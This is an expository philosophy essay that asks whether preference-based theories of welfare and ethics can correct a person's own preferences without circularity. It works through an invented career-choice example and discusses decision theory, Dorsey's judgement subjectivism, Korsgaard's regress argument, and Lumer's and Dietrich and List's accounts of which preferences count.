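# Whether preference-based ethics can correct its own starting preferences without circularity

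## Preferences, desirability and theories that define one by the other

Preference-based ethics is a family of theories that define what is good by what people prefer, or would prefer under better conditions. Some concern one person's welfare, some concern rational choice, and some concern what makes one state of the world morally better than another. Both philosophers and economists hold such theories. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) surveys the welfare version and quotes writers who regard it as the dominant account of welfare of roughly the past century.

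People's preferences can be ignorant, inconsistent or cruel, and it is natural to want a theory of the good that counts such preferences as mistakes. Critics object that a theory that defines goodness in terms of preferences cannot use that definition to judge preferences without circularity. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which preferences the theory uses in its definition and on what it uses them to define.

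In an invented example, Mara is choosing a career, and she ranks law over nursing and nursing over music. Four things matter to her for their own sake. The amount each adds for her, compared with going without it, is 4 for free evenings, 2 for her father's approval, 5 for useful work and 4 for musical expression. Her ranking follows from what she believes each career would bring.

| Career | What Mara believes it would give her | Total |
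|---|---|---|
| Law | Free evenings (4) and her father's approval (2) | 6 |
| Nursing | Useful work (5) | 5 |
| Music | Musical expression (4) | 4 |

Her belief about evenings in law is false. She also wishes she cared less about her father's approval, and she has never performed in public.

### What a preference is

A preference compares two things from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from an impersonal "X is better than Y" and from words like "good", which apply to one thing at a time. Mara weakly prefers law to nursing if she ranks law at least as high as nursing. Her preference is strict if she does not also rank nursing at least as high as law. If she does, she is indifferent between them.

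In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the point of view and defining preferences by choices, so that preferring law would just mean picking it. Most economists did not go that far, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason not to: people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. Another reason comes from ethics. A record of Mara's choices would show that she put law first but nothing about the evenings, and her mistake is about the evenings.

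Mara's ranking of the three careers is an overall (or holistic) preference, which compares whole alternatives, counting everything about them. A basic preference is a preference for a feature or event for its own sake. One can calculate overall rankings from basic preferences, as in the table. Mara's preference for free evenings, which she scores at 4, is basic. A wish to get into law school would not be, since she would want that only for what a career in law would bring. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in their essay collection *Preferences*, call basic preferences "intrinsic" and observe that preference-based moralities usually count only these.

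Adding the values in the table assumes that the features do not interact, so that free evenings are worth 4 to Mara whatever else the job is like. That is a strong assumption about a real person, since somebody with an exhausting job may value a free evening far more than somebody with a dull one.

The preferences described so far are Mara's starting preferences, the ones she actually has and the theory has to work with before any correction. An idealised preference is one she would have under stated better conditions, typically full information, a calm mood and no mistakes in her reasoning. Both basic and overall preferences can be idealised. Mara's actual figure for musical expression is 4, but she has never performed on a stage, and after a year of performing she might put it at 1 or 9. Her wish to care less about her father's approval is a higher-order preference, a preference about which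 preferences to have.

Since there are many kinds of preference, a defender of preference-based ethics has to choose one. Fehige and Wessels, who hold such a theory themselves, see nothing wrong in choosing the concept of preference that makes the theory most plausible. But they insist that defenders say which concept they have chosen, because otherwise the theory "could be free of errors by being free of content". This seems right, but it allows a defender to do all the correcting by definition. If someone refuses to call a foolish want a "preference", their theory will never endorse foolish preferences, because the definition has already excluded them.

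### Numbers for rankings

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents rankings by numbers. Let u be a function that assigns a number to each option. It represents Mara's ranking if, for any two options a and b,

u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when Mara weakly prefers a to b.

The totals 6, 5 and 4 rank three options in the same order as 3, 2 and 1, or 600, 5 and −40. Economists call a function that assigns such numbers an ordinal utility function, because the order of the numbers is the only information in them.

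According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a ranking of finitely many options has an ordinal utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other. It is transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers a to b and b to c, she also weakly prefers a to c.

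We can see why this is enough by giving each option one point for every option, including itself, that Mara does not rank above it. Music gets 1, nursing 2 and law 3. If she weakly prefers a to b, then by transitivity a gets a point wherever b does, so a's score is at least as high. If she does not weakly prefer a to b, then by completeness she strictly prefers b to a, and b gets every point that a gets plus one for itself, so b's score is higher. If she strictly preferred law to nursing, nursing to music and music to law, no scores could match her preferences, because u(law) would have to be greater than itself.

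Adding up basic values takes more than an order. If Mara's figures recorded only that useful work comes above free evenings and free evenings above approval, then 5, 4 and 0.5 would record it just as well as 5, 4 and 2. Law would then come to 4.5 and lose to nursing. So her figures have to measure distances too. The usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, uses gambles. Offer Mara a choice between nursing for certain and a lottery with law and music as the prizes, and find the chance of law at which she is indifferent. On her numbers that chance is one half, because ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. If she held out for a nine-in-ten chance of law, nursing would stand at 5.8, almost level with law. (The method assumes that she values a gamble at the average of its prizes, each weighted by its probability.)

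The zero and the size of the unit for these numbers are a matter of choice, as they are for temperature. The numbers also can't be compared between people. A friend could share Mara's whole ranking, including her ranking of gambles, and look forward to all three careers while Mara dreads them all.

Earlier economists took utility to be pleasure and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. After that, economists treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of representing preferences.

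Decision theorists still sometimes call the numbers "desirabilities", which can be confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that in decision theory the word means desirability according to the agent. In that sense, law is the most desirable career for Mara because she ranks it first. In ethics, desirability is how good an option is for a person, in whatever sense of "good" the theory is meant to define. Someone could accept all the mathematics and still think law would be a terrible career for Mara, because it takes a philosophical thesis to get from "she ranks it higher" to "it is better for her".

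### Rational choice, welfare and moral value

Fehige and Wessels call their version of that thesis "preferentialism". On their account, a rational person does whatever she expects will best satisfy her own preferences, and a moral person does whatever would best satisfy everyone's preferences. Preferentialists connect these claims about rationality and morality through welfare, which they take to consist in the satisfaction of a person's preferences.

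Whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent expects. Mara expects a career in law to leave her evenings free, so it is rational for her to apply to law school, even though her belief is false. When she is unsure what an option would bring, the standard advice is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest sum.

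Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person, not just good as a means. On the preference-based view, as Barrett puts it in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, something is good for me to the extent that I desire it. Heathwood explains that, on standard forms of the theory, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything about it. So the theory already leaves room for one kind of error. Law may be the rational choice for Mara and yet serve her badly, because she will not get the evenings she wants.

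In preference-based ethics, moral value depends on everybody's preferences together. According to the best-known version, preference utilitarianism, people should maximise total preference satisfaction. Other versions give priority to the worst off or aim at a more equal distribution. Any version that adds up different people's satisfaction, or balances one person's against another's, requires comparisons between people that utility numbers alone do not provide. Fehige and Wessels admit that this problem is far from solved.

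A theory can also have the formal structure of a preference without depending on what anyone prefers. For example, ranking actions by how much knowledge they would produce gives a complete and transitive ordering that a utility function can represent, but the ordering is the same whether or not the agent cares about knowledge. Such a theory is not preference-based in the sense that matters here. It is also possible to accept preferentialism about some questions and not others. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, defends the view that attitudes settle what is good for a person and what she has reason to do, but thinks it implausible that they settle what is moral.

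### Why people hold such theories

The motive Fehige and Wessels put first is respect for people's autonomy. In their example, Popeye likes spinach, and eating it conflicts with nothing else he wants, so he has a reason to eat it. Mary doesn't like it and doesn't think it will get her anything she does want. They argue that a conception of reason requiring her to eat it anyway would be dictatorial, and that nobody would want to apply it to their own affairs. The economist John Harsanyi turned the same idea into a principle, "preference autonomy", according to which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person.

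A related argument starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's claim that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Railton wrote that an idea of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good might leave her cold. Sobel finds this convincing but concedes that opponents can fairly reject it as a premise, so he falls back on a narrower claim about matters of taste. If Mara knows what chocolate and vanilla ice cream are like and likes chocolate more, then chocolate is better for her because she likes it more.

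That smaller claim is hard to deny, but preferences about spinach and ice cream need the least correction. Mara might well have the wrong values about her father, a worry nobody has about Popeye and spinach. Sobel accepts that extending the theory beyond taste takes further argument, to answer cases such as John Rawls's imagined man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass.

The desire theory also assumes less than its rivals. If being good for Mara just consists in being wanted by her, a desire theorist need not believe in values that exist apart from anyone's attitudes, or explain how people find out about them. Heathwood lists this fit with a naturalistic picture of the world, one containing only the kinds of facts that science studies, among the main arguments for the theory. A desire theorist can also explain the appeal of rival theories by saying that friendship and knowledge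 look like goods for everyone because nearly everyone wants them.

Sobel suspects, with some reason, that people overrate the appeal to naturalism. Philosophers who think that goodness depends on human nature, regardless of what the individual wants, can also claim to be naturalists. The argument from economy therefore works against only some rival theories.

### Grounding and tracking

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, extends the question to any property and any group of people. In Mara's case, the question is whether musical expression is good for her because she prefers it, or whether she prefers it because it is already good for her. Her preference grounds its value in the first case and tracks it in the second.

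The two accounts agree as long as Mara prefers what is good for her, but they disagree when her preference changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose Mara stops caring about music, and nothing else she wants depends on it. If her preference grounded the value of musical expression, then musical expression is no longer good for her, but if her preference tracked that value, musical expression is as good for her as before and she has stopped noticing.

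The claim that something is good for a person exactly when she prefers it leaves the direction of explanation open, and economists have taken both directions. In 1920, A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and used people's desires to measure it in money. Later welfare economists, Heathwood recounts, dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also distinguishes preference satisfaction as what welfare is from preference satisfaction as mere evidence of welfare. On Pigou's view, a preference can be mistaken because it measures a welfare that exists independently of it. Preference-based ethics defines the good by preferences, so it is committed to the view that preferences ground the good.

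Ordinary experience does not settle the matter. Heathwood notes that when people think about their own interests, they seem to want things because those things are good for them, which is how it would feel if desires tracked value. Mara would probably say that she wants useful work because it is worth doing, though she would hardly say that about chocolate. Walden describes a similar pull in morality, which people want to be really theirs, rooted in human life, but also more than "a chase after our own tails". In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin writes that realists about value hold that it is "discovered, encountered, out in the world", but that most of them make an exception for some areas.

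A mixed view of Mara is therefore possible, on which her preference for free evenings makes them good for her, while her preference for useful work responds to a value the work already has. A fully preference-based theory rules this out, because it holds that all four of her basic preferences determine what is good for her. On that theory, the 2 she gives her father's approval can be too high only relative to something else in Mara, such as her wish to care about it less, and not relative to what his approval is worth independently of her preferences.

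## The circularity objection and its different forms

Mara ranks law above nursing because she has a false belief about her evenings, and most people would call her ranking a mistake. To agree, a preference-based theorist needs some measure of how good each career is for her. If that measure is her own ranking, it can't show that the ranking is mistaken. Critics usually mean this when they call preference-based ethics circular, though they also use the word for other complaints.

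### The argument premise by premise

The argument has two premises and two conclusions.

1. How desirable an option is for a person depends only on its place in her overall ranking.
2. To assess a preference is to compare it with the desirability of the things it ranks.
3. So to assess a preference is to compare it with itself, and every preference passes.
4. If every preference passes, the theory corrects none.

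By premise 1, law is at least as desirable for Mara as nursing exactly when she weakly prefers law to nursing. By premise 2, her weak preference for law is correct exactly when law is at least as desirable for her as nursing. So her preference is correct exactly when she has it.

If a person's current preferences determine which ranking is correct, a change of mind can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose Mara ranks law first on Tuesday, learns that night what evenings are like for lawyers, and ranks nursing first on Wednesday. Each ranking is correct on the day she holds it, so she has corrected nothing. Her new ranking would also be correct if she had started with the truth and someone had talked her out of it.

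The argument assumes that Mara ranks the three careers. If her preferences ran in a circle, none of the careers would have a place in a ranking, so under premise 1, none would have any desirability.

Lumer (1998), in *Which Preferences Shall Be the Basis of Rational Decision?*, helps explain why someone might accept premise 1. He requires a theory of rational decision to allow criticism of at least some of the preferences a person actually has. He also requires it to rely on preferences she actually has, because otherwise it would not reflect her real interests. Premise 1 meets the second requirement in a way that rules out meeting the first. Lumer adds that decision theorists have started from very different sets of preferences, arrived at very different utility functions as a result, and rarely discussed the choice.

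The main replies each deny one of the premises.

| Reply | Premise denied | What Mara's preference for law has to agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Basic preferences | 1 | A total calculated from what she wants for its own sake and the facts about each career |
| Consistency | 2 | Her other preferences |
| Better information | 1 | The ranking she would have if she knew the facts |
| Higher-order preferences | 2 | Her preferences about which preferences to have |

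Realists about value also deny premise 1, but in doing so they give up preference-based ethics. Someone could also accept the whole argument and not be troubled by its conclusion. That attitude would be reasonable toward Popeye's taste for spinach but strange toward Mara's choice of career.

Lumer (2005), in *Intentions Are Optimality Beliefs*, gives a formula that illustrates a denial of premise 1. Under this formula, when someone knows what her options would bring, one option is better than another if and only if the events that come with it have a higher total intrinsic desirability, meaning desirability for their own sake. Mara could calculate these totals and find that they conflict with her ranking.

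However, the same argument applies to basic preferences as to the overall ranking. Free evenings are worth 4 to Mara because that is how strongly she prefers them, so her preference for them is bound to match their value. Whichever preferences a theorist uses to define desirability, those preferences agree with it by definition, and the theorist can use desirability to correct only the others. If the theorist defines desirability by what Mara would prefer with full information, the theorist can correct any of her actual preferences but not the informed ones.

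Lumer thinks that even intrinsic preferences can be corrected. His chapter in the conference volume *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, 2021) describes standards for a person's good that are stricter than decision theory's and allow such correction. His method adopts the criteria behind a person's intrinsic preferences rather than the individual preferences. If he is right, an intrinsic preference must be tested by something other than the desirability of its own object, because it would always pass that test.

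### Definitions that use the word they define

The circularity objection has so far been that no preference could be mistaken. Critics may also mean that the definition of desirability contains the word "desirable", that the case for satisfying preferences assumes that preferences matter, or that the theory can't help someone who hasn't yet formed a preference. These objections need separate answers because a theory can face one without facing the others. For example, if "better for Mara" meant "what Mara would pick", the definition would not be circular, but her picks could never be wrong.

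Whether the definition is circular depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, the definition is not circular. But Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, examines Richard Bradley's view that preferences are all-things-considered judgements about which option is more desirable. That view and premise 1 together imply that law is more desirable for Mara than nursing if she judges it more desirable.

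Some circular definitions are harmless, even if a definition like this looks useless. In 1997 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone proposed a test. A definition is "inferentially circular" if nobody could establish that its conditions are met without first establishing that the defined word applies. Burgess refined the test in 2008 by separating confirming that the conditions are met from ruling them out, and illustrated it with two silly definitions of a cow. The first says that something is a cow if and only if King Charles knows that it is a cow. Nobody can confirm that he knows this without confirming that the animal is a cow, so the definition is inferentially circular. One can still rule out that he knows it independently, by finding that he doesn't believe it. The second definition replaces "knows" with "believes". It is not inferentially circular, because anyone can find out what the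 King believes by asking him, without examining the animal.

It is also false, because the King's opinion doesn't make anything a cow. Passing Humberstone's test shows only that people could use a definition.

The definition of "more desirable" as "judged more desirable" passes for the same reason as the King's beliefs, because Mara can report her judgement before anyone has settled whether law is the better career. But it is unclear what she would be reporting. If "law is more desirable" means "I judge law more desirable", then she is judging that she judges that she judges, and so on, and the series never reaches a claim about law. Burgess faces a similar difficulty in defending the view that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. He answers that people have to see red to know what red is, and that a circular definition at least makes it plain that something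 has to come from experience. A preference-based theorist could say the same about the experience of something striking one as good. That would give Mara's judgement a content, but the theorist would then have to explain why she couldn't be wrong about it.

The long debate about circular definitions of value is instructive here. Franz Brentano wrote in 1889 that the good is what one can love "with a love that is correct". Philosophers now tend to put this in terms of reasons, so that a thing has value if there are reasons to favour it. In Fehige and Wessels's collection, Allan Gibbard starts from a closely related truism, that the preferable of two things is the one it is rational to prefer.

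The usual counterexample is a demon who threatens to torture a woman unless she admires his saucer of mud for its own sake. The threat gives her an excellent reason to admire the mud, even though the mud is worthless. In 2006 Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen proposed counting only those reasons to favour a thing that come from the features that make it valuable. The demon's threat doesn't make the mud valuable, so the reason it gives her doesn't count. But "valuable" now appears in the definition of value, and they concede that the revised definition fails Humberstone's test, since one seems to need to know that a thing is valuable in order to know what makes it valuable.

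A defender can reply that a feature may count towards a thing's value without being enough to make the thing valuable. An art critic might see that the contrast of blue and orange contributes to a painting's beauty and still find the painting crude and not beautiful. In that case people can identify value-making features before they decide whether the thing has value, and the definition avoids the objection. Opponents will say that the painting must then be beautiful in one respect, and I doubt that examples will settle the disagreement.

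Preference-based ethics gains little whichever side is right. The repaired definition allows for many mistaken preferences, because people can prefer things they have no reason to prefer. But identifying those mistakes requires appealing to reasons, which the definition doesn't derive from anyone's preferences.

### Good for me because I believe it is

Dale Dorsey defends a theory of welfare that has the same circular form and in which attitudes do determine what is good for a person. Roughly, he holds that what is good for a person is what she would believe to be good for her. Kelley (2021) reconstructs his argument in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*. Like Railton, Dorsey starts from the thought that a person's good can't be alien to her. A recovering addict may desire a drug without valuing it, and Dorsey thinks counting the drug as good for the addict would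 be alienating. So he bases welfare on what people value, and he takes valuing something for oneself to be believing, under the right conditions, that it is good for oneself.

Dorsey's right conditions address two awkward cases. Someone might believe that being a philosopher is good for her but that none of the activities that make up a philosopher's life are, so Dorsey asks what she would believe if her beliefs were coherent. Someone else might believe that being a philosopher is good for her, but only because she expects fame and fortune, so Dorsey asks whether her belief would survive full consideration of what being a philosopher might be like. On the finished theory, something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it good for her, given coherent beliefs and full consideration of all the relevant ways the thing might be.

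That definition is circular in its wording, since "good for her" appears on both sides, but it can still be used to identify mistakes. If Mara believes that a career in law is good for her only because she wrongly thinks it would leave her evenings free, her belief wouldn't survive full consideration, and Dorsey can say that law is not good for her.

Kelley raises another objection to Dorsey's theory, based on people who have no beliefs of the required kind. In Kelley's example, Felicity is a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, children who love her, real friends and great skill at the piano, and she dies painlessly at eighty-five. Her beliefs about her own good are coherent, since she has none, and we can suppose that she considered everything fully and never wavered. Dorsey's theory therefore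 implies that nothing benefited her after graduate school.

Mallory took a similar seminar and came to the same conclusion. Her captors in a secret prison torture her every day until she dies. Dorsey doesn't discuss what is bad for people, but the natural extension of his theory is that something is bad for a person if she would believe it bad for her. On that view, nothing in the prison harms Mallory, and both women's later lives score zero. Kelley points out that nobody choosing between those two futures for her own sake should be indifferent.

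Eden Lin had already made a similar objection about newborn babies, who like some things and dislike others but have no beliefs about what is good for them. Dorsey replied that a creature able to value things stands in a different relation to its good from one that can't. That reply may work for babies, but it doesn't work for Felicity, who is able to form beliefs about her own good and has answered "no" every time.

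Felicity may be less sincere than she thinks, since she got married and presumably saw something in it. Kelley answers that Felicity could have married because she wanted pleasure for its own sake and expected marriage to bring it, which requires no belief about welfare. A defender of Dorsey could reply that wanting something typically includes an implicit judgement in its favour, so Felicity's desires conflict with her official opinion. This would restore her welfare, but if ordinary wants already contain the judgement, the addict's craving may contain it too. That would be a problem, because the addict's case made judgements look like a better basis for welfare than desires.

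Could fuller information bring Felicity round? At this point the circle in the definition does some damage. The obvious thing to tell her is that her marriage is good for her, but on Dorsey's theory there is no such fact unless she would come to believe it. So full consideration can show Felicity everything about her marriage except the one thing she denies. (David Enoch presses a more general question, which is why anyone who thinks attitudes settle value should want to improve the attitudes first.)

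Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, notes the same restriction on Dorsey's theory while raising a different objection, which concerns attitudes that refer to themselves. It builds on a case of Ben Bradley's, in which Epimenides has only two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly for him, with strength 10. If the second desire is satisfied, his life is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so it goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his life is worth −10 − 5 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

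Dorsey has an answer to the Epimenides case, since it is incoherent to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. Davies therefore constructs a case without this incoherence. Pythagoras has made various judgements about what is good for him, and exactly nine have come true. He has also long held a judgement Davies calls Ten, that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good came true. If Ten comes true, then ten of his judgements have come true, so Ten has not. If Ten doesn't come true, then only nine have, so Ten has come true. Because the other goods and bads in his life balance out to zero, the theory can't even determine whether his life went well or badly.

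Coherence doesn't exclude Pythagoras's judgement Ten. A gourmand who judges that eating Julia Child's recipes is good for her and that eating French food is bad for her has to give up one of these judgements, because the recipes are French and she is judging the same thing both good and bad. By contrast, a customer who wants two cakes and can afford one is merely unlucky. Davies thinks Pythagoras is more like the customer, because if just eight of his other judgements had come true, Ten would have come true too. Full consideration doesn't exclude Ten either. Pythagoras may have begun with a superstition about the number and kept avoiding ten for its own sake after he lost the superstition.

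Valerie Tiberius's theory of welfare can be read as refusing to count values that can't in fact be fulfilled together. On that view, a woman who becomes a chef while still valuing a career in accountancy loses nothing by giving up accountancy, which Davies reasonably finds implausible.

I would not make too much of Pythagoras. Davies grants that even a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, would be puzzled about whether Ten comes true. The hedonist could still say how well the life went, though. And most attitudes about one's own attitudes are nothing like Ten. Mara wishes she cared less about her father's approval, and whether she gets her wish depends on how much she cares about his approval, not on whether the wish itself comes true. The paradox is a reason to restrict some attitudes that refer to themselves, but it doesn't show that a subjectivist can't correct ordinary ones. Philosophers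 still debate theories of this kind, and the *Journal of Ethics* recently published *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025).

### Why act on one's preferences at all

Suppose Mara has her facts right and asks why she should do what best satisfies her preferences. Telling her that she prefers to have her preferences satisfied would not answer her, because that is one more preference and she is asking why preferences count.

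*Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (Tanyi 2017) sets out and extends an argument of this form by Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard originally aimed it at philosophers who believe in irreducible facts about what people have reason to do. One such fact might be the instrumental principle, that a person has some reason to take the means to her ends. Korsgaard imagines someone who accepts this fact but asks why she should care about it. Her opponent might reply that this person has the end of taking the means to her ends, and that following the principle is a means to that end. But this gives her a reason only if she already has reason to take the means to her ends, which is the principle itself. If the opponent appeals instead to her end of doing good, or of doing what reasons support, the reply assumes the principle in the same way.

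Tanyi argues that the problem also affects people who identify reasons with natural facts about desires. In Mark Schroeder's example, Ronnie likes dancing, and the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go because it helps explain why going would promote his desire. Ronnie can accept this and still ask why it should have any authority over him. He may even feel like going, but on Tanyi's reading, Korsgaard's question is whether he has grounds to endorse that feeling, and it would be circular to answer that going satisfies a desire to satisfy his desires.

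Railton responds that the question need not arise. Much rational activity is automatic, and people trust their senses and memories by default, without first judging them reliable. Railton thinks they trust their desires in a similar way, as a source of information about what is valuable. Tanyi objects, drawing on T. M. Scanlon, that even automatic activity depends on standing judgements about which considerations are good grounds for action. People seldom question those judgements, but they can. Defenders of preference-based ethics would also find Railton's response awkward to borrow, because it implies that desires track value, while their own view is that desires ground it.

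Tanyi concludes that none of the available responses works without serious drawbacks. But this problem differs from the one about Mara's ranking. Korsgaard's question is about the authority of a standard, and it applies to any theory that identifies reasons with facts, including theories on which preferences are often wrong. A realist who told Mara that law was objectively bad for her would also have to answer it. A preference-based theorist who answered it would be no closer to showing that Mara's ranking could be mistaken.

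Another of Korsgaard's objections is much closer to Mara's case. She argues that nobody could violate the instrumental principle as she reads it in empiricists such as Bernard Williams, and that a principle nobody can violate can't guide anyone. Tanyi thinks other work has refuted this objection to views like Williams's. Still, guidance does seem to require the possibility of error, and this is why line 4 of the argument about Mara is worrying.

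### Advice for someone who has not decided

Decision theorists also disagree about guidance. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the philosopher Martin Peterson's contrast between two ways of relating preferences to utilities. On the standard approach, which the post calls "ex post", a person first states her preferences among risky acts. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, a theorem shows that she chooses as if she were assigning probabilities and utilities to outcomes and maximising expected utility. The utilities are derived from her preferences, so she can't prefer an act because of its expected utility. On Peterson's "ex ante" approach, she first assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes, then uses them to work out which act to prefer.

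Peterson imagines a forty-year-old woman who wants advice about whether to divorce her husband. An adviser taking the standard approach would tell her to work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then check that those preferences are consistent. If they are, she may do as she likes, but she sought advice because she didn't know whether she preferred divorce.

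Mara would be in the same position if she were still undecided. Lumer observes that "Which action shall I take?" can be a request for advice or for a prediction. If the most desirable career is by definition the one Mara ranks first, both requests have the same answer. When she asks which career would be best for her, she learns that it is whichever one she ends up ranking first.

Peterson's approach lets her compare careers before she has any ranking of them. Suppose she learns that a lawyer has a one in four chance of free evenings. She values law at 6 with free evenings and 2 without them, so its expected utility is ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3, which is less than the 5 she assigns to nursing. If she had already ranked law first, this result would count against that ranking.

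The complaint about the standard approach is easy to exaggerate, though. If Mara prefers law to nursing and nursing to music, but has never compared law with music, transitivity requires her to prefer law to music. Her attitudes to simple gambles can likewise settle her attitudes to complicated ones. A commenter on the post similarly defends the approach as extrapolating from cases people are sure about. So the approach leaves her without guidance only where her other preferences don't fix the answer, but those are often the cases where people most want help.

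Peterson also has to say where the utilities of outcomes come from. One of his proposals derives them from a person's uncertainty about her own choices. If she thinks she is twice as likely to choose salmon as tuna, salmon has twice the utility for her. Another commenter found a problem with this. A person might be certain that she would take $30 over $20, think she is equally likely to choose a particular photo or $30, and think she is three times as likely to choose the photo as $20. The photo then has three times the utility of $20 and the same utility as $30, so she should be only three times as likely to take $30 as $20, which contradicts her certainty. A further oddity came up in the same discussion. Once she knows that salmon has the higher utility, she will be sure of choosing it, and she will no longer have the uncertainty from which that utility was derived.

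Working from outcomes to acts also doesn't test the figures a person starts with. One commenter recalls a calculation of an optimal diet that prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar a day. The arithmetic was correct, and the remedy was to change what the calculation counted as a good diet. Mara can use Peterson's method if she already knows how much free evenings and useful work matter to her. If she can't decide that, the method gives her no more help than the woman got about her divorce.

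## Separating basic preferences from overall rankings

One reply to the circularity objection is to treat the things Mara wants for their own sake as the theory's input and her ranking of the careers as an output. She can then start from her own values and still rank the careers wrongly by the standard of those values.

### The first correction of Mara's ranking

Suppose Mara finds out that lawyers work most evenings. A career in law would still please her father, so it is worth 2 to her instead of 6. Nursing stays at 5 and music at 4, so law should move from first to last in her ranking.

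The calculation uses only Mara's four basic values and the facts about the careers, so someone could do it without knowing which career she puts first. It therefore doesn't use her preference for law over nursing to judge that same preference. The preference was already a mistake on Tuesday, before she learned about the evenings. If someone had talked her out of a true belief about the careers, her new ranking would have been worse than her old one.

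Financial advice often takes a person's desires as they are and corrects her beliefs, which Hubin (1991) calls a "hybrid" evaluation. In an example from *Irrational Desires*, a friend who knows little about finance wants only to make money in the stock market and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. Her adviser knows that the stock is about to crash, so it would be perverse to tell her to buy because of her mistaken belief.

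The correction doesn't change Mara's basic values, and the result depends on them. Law falls below nursing only because she values her father's approval less than useful work. If she had given his approval a 6, law would be worth 6 even with no free evenings, and she would be right to keep it first. The facts about lawyers' hours don't support the view that nobody should choose a career to please a parent. They also give her no reason to change the 4 she gives musical expression, though she has never performed in public.

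### Which preferences belong in the base

The correction works only if the theorist leaves Mara's preference for law out of the inputs, and that takes a principle for choosing preferences. Lumer draws on more general principles to derive twelve conditions for this choice. One of those principles is epistemic rationalisation, which broadly means removing mistakes of belief and reasoning. Among other things, the conditions require that the base contain only intrinsic preferences, and that these enter it through the criteria behind them.

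Lumer (2021), a later handbook chapter in *Präferenzen, Nutzen und ihre Aggregation*, helps explain both conditions. An instrumental desire combines an intrinsic desire with a belief about what leads to what. If Mara wants to get into law school for the sake of her evenings, her false belief is part of that desire, and a theory that takes the desire as an input also takes in the mistake. Intrinsic desires contain no such belief about consequences, but Lumer thinks they still contain a judgement that their object meets the person's own standards to a certain degree, and this judgement can be false.

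Suppose Mara's standard for musical expression is how much she enjoys it over all the hours she spends on it. She gives it a 4 because she remembers a few exhilarating evenings at the piano and forgets the weeks of scales. By that standard, she should perhaps give it a 3. Lumer can therefore correct an intrinsic preference by comparing it with the standard behind it.

He starts from the person's own criteria partly for a moral reason, that deciding for people what their interests are would be paternalistic and might alienate or even exploit them. His other reason is practical: people won't base decisions on a measure of utility in which they don't recognise their interests. But he also wants their mistakes corrected, and he complains that expected utility theory makes preferences coherent but doesn't even begin to deal with false factual beliefs. Mara's original ranking is complete and transitive,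 so that theory gives no reason to change it.

The criteria are then the new inputs, and Lumer requires them to be stable under enlightenment, meaning that no true information would lead the person to abandon this way of evaluating things. He also thinks that human psychology largely fixes the criteria and that thinking can change them very little. So a criterion could fail the test, but if it passes, Lumer has no further standard by which to call it wrong.

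Stability does exclude some desires that people have for their own sake. An enraged person may want to hurt whoever provoked her, and not as a means to feeling better. Lumer (1997), in *The Content of Originally Intrinsic Desires and of Intrinsic Motivation*, argues that such desires change too much over time to serve as a basis for rational utility. If Mara were furious with her father and wanted to hurt him by turning down law, Lumer would leave that desire out of the sum, and few people would object. But the desire rests on no false belief. The theorist excludes it by adding a sensible requirement that aims be stable, which Mara may not care about at the height of her anger.

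This whole proposal depends on the notion of intrinsic desirability, the subject of Antonella Corradini's reply, *Intrinsic Desirabilities*, in Fehige and Wessels's collection.

### Preferences built from properties

Economists usually take preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a formal account of how they arise, in which a person's preferences between options follow from the properties of those options that matter to her at the time. They call such properties "motivationally salient". Let M be the set of salient properties. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She weakly prefers option x to option y in state M exactly when

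{properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.

Their example is a choice between four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. If both properties are salient, the person ranks the cakes in that order. If only sweetness is salient, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers either of them to the other two. If neither property is salient, she is indifferent between all four. The same weighing relation generates all of these rankings.

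So preferences can change a great deal without any mistake. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to care whether food tasted rich and who, after having gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. The new ranking doesn't correct the old one, because their account doesn't imply that either set of salient properties is the right one to have. They regard that as a question for psychology. Lumer, by contrast, asks which inputs a person's good should rest on.

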